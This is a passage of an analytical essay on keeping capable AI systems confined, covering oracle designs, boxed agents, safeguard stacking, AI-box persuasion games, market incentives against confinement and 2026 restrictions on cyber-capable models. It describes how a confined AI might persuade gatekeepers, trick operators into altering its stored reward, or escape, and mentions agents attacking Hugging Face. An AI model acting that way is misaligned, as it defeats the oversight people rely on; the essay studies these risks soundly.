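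Armstrong and O'Rourke used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A published prediction was partly self-fulfilling, because the company then made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's errors fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read its answer.

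That gap would be a nuisance to an investor. It hardly matters to the laboratory, because an electrolyte lasts just as long whatever the scientists have read about it. Questions about chemistry therefore suit this design better than questions about people. The laboratory does have to pay for the tests, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone really tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. The scoring program must also resist tampering. And the scientists mustn't take a hidden question to a second oracle, or the first may predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. (*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.)

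Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a list of answers that people already consider safe. Suppose the laboratory's chemists list 1,024 mixtures of well-understood ingredients. They can test 20 at a time, and each test takes three months, so testing the whole list would take 13 years. An oracle with a good grasp of chemistry might name the best mixture at once, and its choice conveys only 10 bits. If the list really contains nothing dangerous, the answer is safe however intelligent the oracle is. This is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim that using a system always reduces safety, though a modest one, because the oracle can't suggest a mixture the chemists didn't think of.

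A confined oracle also can't answer many questions quickly. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that supply five bits each. Each half could be safe by itself while the two together form a dangerous message. They conclude that people should score each answer before asking for the next, and that the oracle's reward should depend on its next answer alone. If a laboratory followed this strictly and tested each answer for three months, 20 answers would take five years.

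### Specialists that know very little

An oracle built this way may know everything and is limited only in what it can tell people. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed limiting what the system knows. He assumed that AI systems could already improve themselves rapidly, that nobody could see what was going on inside them, and that people were certain to use them anyway.

Developers would ask one of these systems to write the smallest program, by minimum description length (MDL), that could still learn in general. It would leave out vocabulary, history and plans about the outside world, because it can learn without them. The developers would then teach separate copies one subject each, controlling all their input. Each copy would work on an assigned problem with a set amount of computing power and deliver an answer. Afterwards the developers could restore the copy's saved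 version, erasing whatever it had learned from the problem.

Drexler thought this could produce systems with superhuman skill at proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft but no knowledge of language or politics. That is a good answer to the red and blue cars example, because a system specialized in electrolytes would struggle to scheme against its technicians if it had never learned that they exist.

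But a specialist model might infer more than its teachers intended. Drexler conceded that the limits of inference are clear in some subjects and extraordinarily hard to judge in others. He also warned that safe specialists could add up to a risky system, and the laboratory would soon run into this problem. A model that knew only electrochemistry couldn't search an archive of papers written in English. Drexler would add another specialist to translate between the users and the other models, but the combined system would then understand both chemists and chemistry, which would bring it much closer to being general again. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that even a component that only does mathematics needs care, because a larger AI might exploit the component's flaws to manipulate the user.

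Developers of today's general assistants instead train one model on an enormous range of text and restrict it afterwards, which is why the laboratory's model has far more knowledge than it needs.

### Sealing the operator in the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, whose computer is locked in a room with a human operator. BoMAI learns from rewards and works in separate episodes. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. While the door is shut, no information can leave the room, even through side channels. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

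BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when the operator has already given that reward. Escaping or gaining power over the world therefore wouldn't help it, even if it understood how to escape, which is why Cohen and colleagues call the agent "unambitious".

The reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, which creates a loophole. The agent might come to believe that this stored number is what counts, and could then trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change it. Cohen and colleagues try to prevent this by making the agent favour descriptions of the world that need little memory. They give each candidate description a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the memory it uses during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a description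 that needs ten more units of memory starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A description that tracks both the room and the outside world should need more memory than one that tracks only the room, so it should start with less weight.

They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually use only "benign" descriptions. In these, the reward for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent caused during that episode. The proof assumes that

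- accurate descriptions which aren't benign really do need more memory than the true one;
- the true description is among those the agent considers;
- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of learning agents and found that, among those with above-median scores, agents in larger environments used more memory. Nobody can build BoMAI, because it has to consider something like every possible computer program to be sure of including the truth. The researchers themselves call it "wildly intractable". The word "eventually" is another weakness, since the theorem gives no date. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside to make plans.

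Another problem for the laboratory is that the operator has to give the reward before the door opens, but a battery test takes months. Unless she stays in the room that long, her reward can reflect only how good the battery design looks. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They think this is tolerable because people can discover a faulty answer later and come back better informed. That is reasonable if the battery goes flat too soon, but less reassuring if it catches fire, because an agent with no interest in the outside world has no reason to protect that world.

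### Rationing a capable system

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) thinks confinement could hold a roughly human-level system for a while if operators used many safeguards and didn't run the system too often, but he doesn't expect it to hold a superintelligence.

Turchin models confinement on a nuclear power plant, where engineers try to keep the chain reaction at a safe level and rely on the outer walls only if that fails. He counts about 30 safeguards that operators could combine, and supposes that each one fails 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This is low for such poor safeguards, but it depends heavily on their independence. If a single flaw could disable all of them in one case out of five, the chance of failure would be at least 20%, no matter how many more he added. The 4% also applies to only one attempt to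 get past the safeguards. Over 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is about half.

Turchin therefore wants to ration the uses. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error each time, operators can use it 1,000 times and still have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. This could suit a system that people reserve for a few very hard problems, such as ageing, but not the laboratory. If its 1,000 scientists each ask 10 questions a day, they use the system 10,000 times on the first day, which is ten times Turchin's ration. At his error rate, the chance of a disaster that day is 63%. To keep the risk for a whole year down to 10%, the chance per question would have to be about 1 in 35 million.

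Turchin suggests getting more from limited use of the capable system by asking it to write a tool, such as a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs. People could then run that program as often as they liked. But someone would have to make sure the code did nothing else, and they would face the same problem as Alice.

His estimate of a safe level is a guess. He thinks a system equal to about 10 people working together might be useful and still controllable, but he expects one above the level of 1,000 people to break most defences. He partly agrees with the objection, writing that a very effectively isolated AI would be "rather useless" except for abstract mathematics.

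### Does mathematics rule confinement out?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The argument relies on a result from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can correctly predict, for every possible program and input, whether that program will ever stop running.

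Suppose a perfect harm checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. T can't hurt anyone by itself, so the new program is harmful exactly when T stops. Checking the new program for harm would then reveal whether T stops. No program can determine that for every T, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

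The proof is valid, but it applies to a checker that must be right about every possible program. Some individual programs can still be proved harmless, such as one that prints the date and stops.

The result also doesn't rule out a cautious checker. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if its controls stop it whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. An operator who gives up the second requirement can block every program the checker can't clear. This stops all harmful programs but also some harmless ones, and the loss of usefulness depends on how many harmless programs the checker rejects.

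The proof also applies only if the confined system can do something harmful, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans. The laboratory's menu is supposed to leave such operations out. If it does, nobody has to predict what the model will compute, because the result can only be a choice among 20 actions. People still have to set limits, such as a maximum temperature, that keep those actions harmless in every order and with every permitted input. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about chemistry, which the theorem doesn't cover.

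Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that engineers can verify restricted programs and do so for train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence under such restrictions would be no help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because it would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but they haven't proved that safe systems are useless. A battery laboratory can test that claim by counting how many good electrolytes it gets from a restricted system.

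### Could the system talk its way out?

Confinement also depends on the people who maintain it, and a system that exchanges text with them might persuade them to relax it. Yudkowsky tested this in a role-play. He played a confined AI in a private chat and bet the other person that he could convince them to let him out. They staked $20 and he staked nothing. He won, and he says in *If Anyone Builds It* that he used no trick such as offering them $21.

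According to Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Yudkowsky has played five such games and Justin Corwin 26. Each persuaded the gatekeeper many times, but not always. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his and set no time limit.

These games are weak evidence about AI. There were only 31, the players weren't a random sample, and nobody has published the text of Yudkowsky's games, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded the gatekeepers who gave in. The gatekeepers also knew that no dangerous machine would get out if they lost. The games do show that a firm intention to say no isn't a reliable barrier, even against a human who can only send text.

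The design determines what a persuaded person can do. If one operator can release the AI, it has to persuade only that person. Turchin would let only a group decide on release, keep the operators' personal details from the AI, and build in delays so that people have time to think. In the battery laboratory, no scientist can connect the servers to the internet just by agreeing to it, although one could still carry a message out or approve a bad experiment. An oracle that can only pick from a list can't present an argument.

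### Below, around and far above human experts

The objection has little force for a system less capable than the laboratory's own experts. A chemist can read each proposal and see why it might work, so she isn't unknowingly carrying out someone else's plan. The system is still useful because it can work through 1,024 mixtures quickly and consistently. Turchin thinks that an oracle of average human intelligence could run a billion times without any danger of taking over the world, though it might cause local accidents. This probably understates the danger if the copies can cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. But if the copies are kept separate and limited to a short list of options, the laboratory gains a good deal of safety while losing little usefulness.

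The model's level of ability is also hard to judge, because its abilities don't all improve together. A model can be worse than a good chemist at designing electrolytes but better at persuading people to use a bad one. The laboratory should judge the model by the ability that most threatens its confinement, which may be unrelated to battery research.

When a model is roughly as capable as human experts, scientists won't always follow its reasoning, but they can still test its results. Confinement then has to withstand a system that looks for weaknesses as skilfully as a professional would, and experiments have to guard against sabotage as well as error. The laboratory can test designs under conditions that the model didn't know about in advance, sell the first battery cells in small numbers, and favour products simple enough that a fault would be hard to hide. These precautions slow the laboratory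 down, perhaps by years for such a widely used product, but it would still have something to sell at the end.

For systems far more capable than human experts, the objection is mostly right. A blueprint for a machine that nobody understands can pass every test people think of and still do something they didn't want. Cohen and colleagues' agent might avoid this if anyone could build it, and Drexler's specialists might if they stayed ignorant. Otherwise, people can safely ask only questions where they can vet every possible answer beforehand or a simple program can check the answer completely. A laboratory could safely ask such a system which of its 1,024 mixtures to test first, but it shouldn't ask for a new kind of battery and build whatever the system proposes.

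## Why do competitive markets favour general assistants?

The battery laboratory can get useful work out of a confined model, at least while the model isn't far more capable than the laboratory's chemists. But the company that trained the model could sell laboratories a model limited to a short menu of actions, or sell everyone a general assistant. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to choose the general assistant. *If Anyone Builds It* begins its answer with "They won't" when it discusses whether developers can keep an AI in a box.

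The prediction that companies won't constrain their AI systems rests largely on financial incentives. One general product can serve every buyer, wider permissions make it more useful, and its sales fund the next model. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company. The sales figures for 2026 mostly fit this argument. But the prediction is still too strong, because some customers pay for confined systems and a company can sometimes remove a dangerous ability without losing much revenue.

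### One product for every buyer

Suppose, with invented prices, that the laboratory pays $200 a month for each of its 1,000 scientists, or $2.4 million a year. If the general assistant's 100 million users each pay $20 a month, its developer earns $24 billion a year. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A developer that sold only to such laboratories would need about 83 of them to recover that cost in a year, before paying to run the model.

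The developer could sell the same weights to other trades, with a different menu for each. But somebody has to find out what a dental practice or a customs office needs, build the tools and test them together. If that costs $5 million per menu, a trade that would bring in less than that never gets one. A general assistant can serve that trade without this work, because the customers find their own uses for it.

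OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, and no list of 20 actions would suit them all. OpenAI also sells to particular professions. One version of its ChatGPT Work product helps investment banks write research notes and build financial models. Adapting a general product for bankers is much cheaper than building a new one.

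### Taking people out of the loop

A general assistant is more valuable when it can act without waiting for someone. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern compares AIs that only supply information for people to act on with AIs that act on their own. Gwern expects customers to prefer the second kind unless it is considerably worse, arguing that people want to reach their destination more than they want good advice about which route to drive.

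Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, a faster algorithm can at most double the firm's speed.

The pressure to remove the overseer grows as models improve. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to process an invoice and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. Dropping the clerk saves 10% of the time. If a better model needs only 54 seconds, the clerk accounts for more than half the time, and a firm that drops her more than doubles its output, even though she may still catch as many errors as before.

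The person working with an AI may also stop being much help. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play using chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

Gwern also argues that systems which can act will become more intelligent, because they can choose what to try next and learn from the result. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, reached professional level by learning to predict moves in records of human games, but it needed to play against itself to become better than any human. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a system that can't act.

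These are good arguments for autonomy, but they offer little support for breadth. AlphaGo could only place stones on a board. A trading algorithm can act in microseconds without approval, but it can only buy and sell. The battery laboratory's model could queue experiments all night without approval or an email account. Most of the actions that Gwern thinks help a system learn, such as choosing which examples to study, don't require access to anyone's files either.

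Competitive markets favour general assistants because their customers seldom describe a job beforehand, and restricted agents tend to complete fewer tasks when nobody can describe the job in advance. If Anyone Builds It notes that Microsoft and Apple already bundle their devices and software with AI that can see a user's email, photos and calendar. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, If Anyone Builds It says that developers make AIs act on their own because it makes business sense and their users want it.

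Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of such agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". The essay also lists an opposing view from Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which holds that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents.

So far, customers' purchases have supported Gwern's argument. Business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, earlier than the company had projected. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) lists coding agents among the reasons. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales that year, partly through its own coding tool. A coding agent has to run commands and change files, so it needs about the widest permissions a computer can offer.

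### Sales pay for the next model

Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, citing the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing, reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A developer that released no better model for six months would be selling the kind of product that customers were already leaving.

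Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so it must pay them whether it serves 1,000 scientists or 100 million people, but its customers mostly pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that slow growth could therefore leave the company short of cash.

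OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, but its operating loss was $10.9 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Because its losses exceed its revenue, OpenAI depends on investors, who are paying for growth.

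According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also warns investors that its precautions may hold back its models while less careful rivals move ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning isn't good evidence of how much safety precautions hold Anthropic back in practice. It does show that the company sees the problem the same way as the economists who study it.

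### Most of the loss falls on other people

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why market incentives might not make AI safe enough. A company has good reason to prevent harm to customers who can see the risk and will pay less for a dangerous product, but less reason to prevent harm to anyone else. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, any further harm costs it nothing.

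In an invented example, two firms each choose between selling a confined system and selling a general assistant. If both sell confined systems, each makes a profit of 5 and the risk of a catastrophe is 1%. If both sell general assistants, each still makes 5, because they split the same customers, but the risk is 4%. If only one sells a general assistant, it takes most of the customers and makes 8, the other makes 2, and the risk is 2.5%. A catastrophe costs each firm 50, whichever firm caused it.

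The table shows what the first firm can expect, after subtracting the risk times the loss.

| | Rival confines | Rival goes general |
|---|---|---|
| Firm confines | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 |
| Firm goes general | 8 − 1.25 = 6.75 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Deploying a general assistant leaves the firm 2.25 better off whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both deploy general assistants and end up with 3 each, although they would have had 4.5 each if both had confined their systems. Economists call this a collective action problem. Neither firm has to be reckless or indifferent to the danger for this to happen, since each has correctly counted its own share of the loss.

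The firm's own loss would have to be much larger to change its decision. Going general brings in an extra profit of 3 in either column, from 5 to 8 or from 2 to 5. It also adds 1.5 percentage points of risk in either column. If the firm's own loss is L, it confines only when

3 < 0.015 × L

which means L has to be more than 200. In general, a firm confines only if the extra profit is smaller than the added risk multiplied by its own loss.

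The firm may not have much to lose. If these are yearly figures and investors value the firm at 30 times its yearly profit of 5, it is worth 150, and even the prospect of losing all of that would not deter it. A higher share price would help, but an AI company's share price is usually high because investors expect it to sell very widely. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes this tension at Anthropic, where a valuation expected to exceed $1 trillion depends on the continued spread of a technology that its developers say could cause worldwide harm.

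### A race with a finishing line

In the two-firm example, the reward for taking risks is more customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a starker case, in which the reward is being the first to build an extremely powerful AI.

In their model, n teams compete. Each has a random ability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

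Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If all the teams take the same precautions, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and it has now made its own AI more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

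s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that works out above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, which means the gap between the best and worst possible team matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
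|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The race is also safer when ability matters more than cutting corners. If ability hardly matters, the only stable outcome is that no team takes any precautions.

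Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' progress makes things worse. A team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that knows nothing about its rivals and could already be far ahead. AI companies can test each other's products as soon as they go on sale, so they are probably closer to knowing their rivals' capabilities than to knowing nothing.

The model fits the market for assistants only loosely. It describes a race that ends with one winner, who alone can cause a disaster, whereas companies that sell assistants keep competing and several of them could cause one. Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race and acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes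 from recent models, so falling behind seems costly even if getting ahead brings only a brief advantage.

Subtracting s from c also implies that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, objects that a team may need some safety for its AI to work in the real world. An assistant that deletes customers' inboxes won't sell well, so its developer has a commercial reason to make it reliable. It is harder to make this argument for confinement, because even a perfectly reliable assistant would lose customers if it couldn't reach their inboxes.

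### Free copies within months

A developer that confines its best model also has to consider the models that others release openly. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyberattack skills at six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as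 large as public tests suggest. Even a lag of eight months would be short.

Suppose the figures in the two-firm example cover a year, and a free model of equal ability appears after four months and creates the same danger whatever the firm does. Confining its own model then avoids only a third of the added risk, or 0.5 percentage points. If a general product would still earn the extra 3, the loss needed to deter the firm from selling one rises from 200 to 600. But the free model might also take the firm's customers. If the extra profit ends after four months, the firm gives up only 1 by confining its model, and the loss needed to deter it falls back to 200.

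In 2026 closed models kept most of their earning power. Yeni Şafak reports that a Chinese company, Moonshot, was selling its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models grew from 13% of text traffic in April to more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to use open models for bulk work and pay for the best model for important tasks, which suggests a threshold nearer to 600.

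A delay of a few months can still be useful. UK AISI describes the lag in cyber skills as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before similar skills become available without safeguards. Defenders need that time. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

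Open weights also help some of the people who want confinement. The battery laboratory could download an open-weight model, run it on its isolated servers and write its own menu of permitted actions, without persuading any developer to sell it a confined product. However, anyone else could download the same model and run it without a menu.

### Buyers who pay for confinement

Some buyers have good reasons to want a system with tight limits. A hospital has to keep patient records confidential, a bank has to account for its payments, and a defence ministry must assume that foreign states are trying to break in. Cloud companies already serve such customers. In 2024, for example, Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies a version of GPT-4 on a network with no connection to the internet.

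These buyers usually pay for control over their data, though. Mowshowitz lists concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model among the reasons for the company's slower third quarter, so customers do seem to care about this. But a bank can keep all its data on its own servers and still let an assistant read every employee's email and run code across its network.

Buyers are more likely to want an agent with a short list of allowed actions when the job is well defined and mistakes are expensive. The simulated airline agents, for example, served customers better once a program enforced the airline's rules. A bank might prefer an agent that can check a loan application but can't approve one.

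Such buyers can make cooperation between firms easier. Askell and colleagues write p for the probability, in a firm's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate, which here means confine. The firm should confine if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both confine, b if it confines alone, c if it goes general alone, and d if both go general. In the original example no value of p is high enough, because going general always pays. Trust makes no difference.

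Suppose that customers distrust a firm that takes risks its rival avoids, so a firm that goes general alone makes 5.5 instead of 8. Subtracting its expected loss from a catastrophe leaves 4.25, which is less than the 4.5 it gets if both firms confine. The firm should then confine if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will, which is a lot of trust to place in a competitor. But if hospitals and banks also raise a lone confined firm's profit from 2 to 4, the firm needs to be only 50% sure. If they raise that profit above 4.25, the firm does better by confining whatever its rival does.

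It is hard to tell how close the real market is to any of these cases. Businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, but that figure doesn't separate those that want a confined system from those that want an agent with wide access to their computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes much of the company's recent growth to agents that automate customers' work, which suggests that wide access currently sells better.

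A company can also serve both groups. Microsoft sold intelligence agencies access to an isolated copy of GPT-4 while millions of other people used the same model over the internet. The agencies' demand for confinement made their own use safer but gave no one a reason to withdraw the general product.

### Would customers or courts punish a reckless firm?

Reputation works well against harms that happen often enough for customers to notice. If one assistant deletes files twice as often as another, reviewers will find out. Reputation works less well against rare catastrophes, because customers learn very little about firms' policies from years without one. In the two-firm example, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if both firms confine and 66% if both go general.

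OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in public view in the summer of 2026, but any damage to OpenAI's reputation wasn't enough to stop customers from buying. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half that quarter. This is only a partial test, because better models and large price cuts probably account for much of the rise, and sales might have grown faster without the attack. Sales were also flat in October and November, after the September escape, although there are many other possible reasons.

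Anthropic warns investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business. Even an accident far less serious than a catastrophe could do such harm, so companies may restrict a product mainly to avoid embarrassment from smaller accidents.

Liability should be a stronger deterrent, since it can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. Askell and colleagues consider why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too gain from reaching the market first. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market together make failures expensive enough to discourage it. Competition therefore doesn't inevitably give companies an incentive to cut corners.

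But liability deters a firm only up to the firm's value. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 worth of harm, and a firm worth 150 would have to pay everything it has. Selling a general assistant adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which is 150 of expected harm to the world. The firm's own expected loss rises by only 2.25 and its profit rises by 3, so it still sells the general assistant, even when the law is fully enforced.

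### Where the two-firm example misleads

The two firms choose once, whereas real companies choose again with every release. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is easier when players meet repeatedly, because each can retaliate. Suppose both firms confine their assistants, and each will switch permanently to a general assistant if the other does. Compared with continuing to confine, a firm that switches first gains 2.25 in the first year and loses 1.5 in every later year. Confining is therefore the better choice for a firm that values next year's profit at more than 60% of this year's.

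Most companies value next year more than the example assumes, so it may be too gloomy. But the threat of retaliation works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and outsiders can't easily inspect a sandbox. The threat also becomes clumsy with more firms, because retaliating against one offender endangers everyone. It has no effect on someone who has already published the weights.

The example also assumes that the firms know the risk. If a firm believes that going general adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk instead of 1.5, the loss needed to deter it rises from 200 to 3,000. Such low estimates may help to explain why AI companies sell general assistants even though the people who run them would suffer in a worldwide catastrophe like everyone else, and most of them presumably value their own and their families' lives above the company's share price. Anthropic, for example,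 sells a general assistant while telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A developer might think that its own product adds very little risk, or that a less careful company would take its place. *If Anyone Builds It* expects a developer that kept its AI tightly constrained to lose control of the future in this second way. Both beliefs are convenient for a company with $895 billion of commitments, though neither is absurd, and every developer can hold both at once.

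Total profit in the example is always 10, so going general only moves money from one firm to the other. Real general assistants also attract new customers and benefit the people who use them. A full comparison would count those benefits, which could easily outweigh mild risks. The example leaves them out because it models firms' choices, and a firm mostly cares about benefits it can charge for.

The prediction that developers won't confine their systems also depends on where the confinement applies, because commercial pressure is much stronger on a finished product than on a model in training. OpenAI's tighter security for training delayed its research, but no customer lost a feature, because customers don't use models that are still being trained.

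Even there, a firm can usually choose something between a 20-action menu and no limits at all. Suppose a few abilities, such as breaking into computers, account for half of the 1.5 points of added risk but only a tenth of the extra profit. Withholding them costs the firm 0.3 and avoids 0.75 points of risk, which is worthwhile for any firm that would lose more than 40 in a catastrophe. Both firms in the example would lose 50, so each would withhold those abilities without any agreement and still sell a general assistant that does nearly everything else.

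## What happened when developers restricted their strongest models?

In the two-firm example, each firm does best by withholding a few abilities that carry much of the risk and earn little money. AI companies did roughly this several times in 2026, and sometimes kept a whole model from the public for a while. The table lists the main cases and a much earlier one, GPT-2. The developers chose all of these restrictions themselves, except what the US government ordered in June.

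| Model | Who had access | What other people couldn't use | How long | What ended it | Similar models elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | The full-size model | About 9 months | OpenAI published it | Outsiders had built a copy |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40, later 200, organisations | The whole model | 63 days | Anthropic sold a filtered equivalent, Fable 5 | OpenAI was finishing one |
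| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US order | Nobody, then some US organisations | Both models | 19 days for Fable 5 | A new filter and government approval | Yes, for the flaws in dispute |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | The whole model | 13 days | Public release | Fable 5, from 1 July |
| GPT‑6 Astra | The public, with more for trusted testers | Its strongest cyber abilities | From September | OpenAI presented the limit as initial | Gemini 4 Argon, within a month |
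| GPT‑6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The whole model | Open-ended | – | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security teams and Google staff | The whole model | 13 days | Release to paying customers | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT‑6 Astra |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to spread misinformation, so it released only a weaker one, as Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* recounts. By November it had released the full model. The expected harm didn't occur, and some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get into the news, according to RubicOnline (2026).

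OpenAI released the model because the danger looked smaller than it had in February. Withholding it had also become rather pointless, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own full-size copy in August. Neither sales nor better safeguards explain the release, since OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019 and couldn't attach a reliable filter to weights that anyone could download and change.

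RubicOnline uses the episode to cast doubt on Anthropic's claims about Mythos, though it accepts that Mythos is impressive. The comparison is a fair warning that developers can misjudge their own models. But Anthropic could point in 2026 to flaws its model had already found in working software, while OpenAI was guessing in 2019 what people might do with fluent text.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

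Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to just over 40 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser, including one in the security-focused OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It could also write code to exploit them. Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands.

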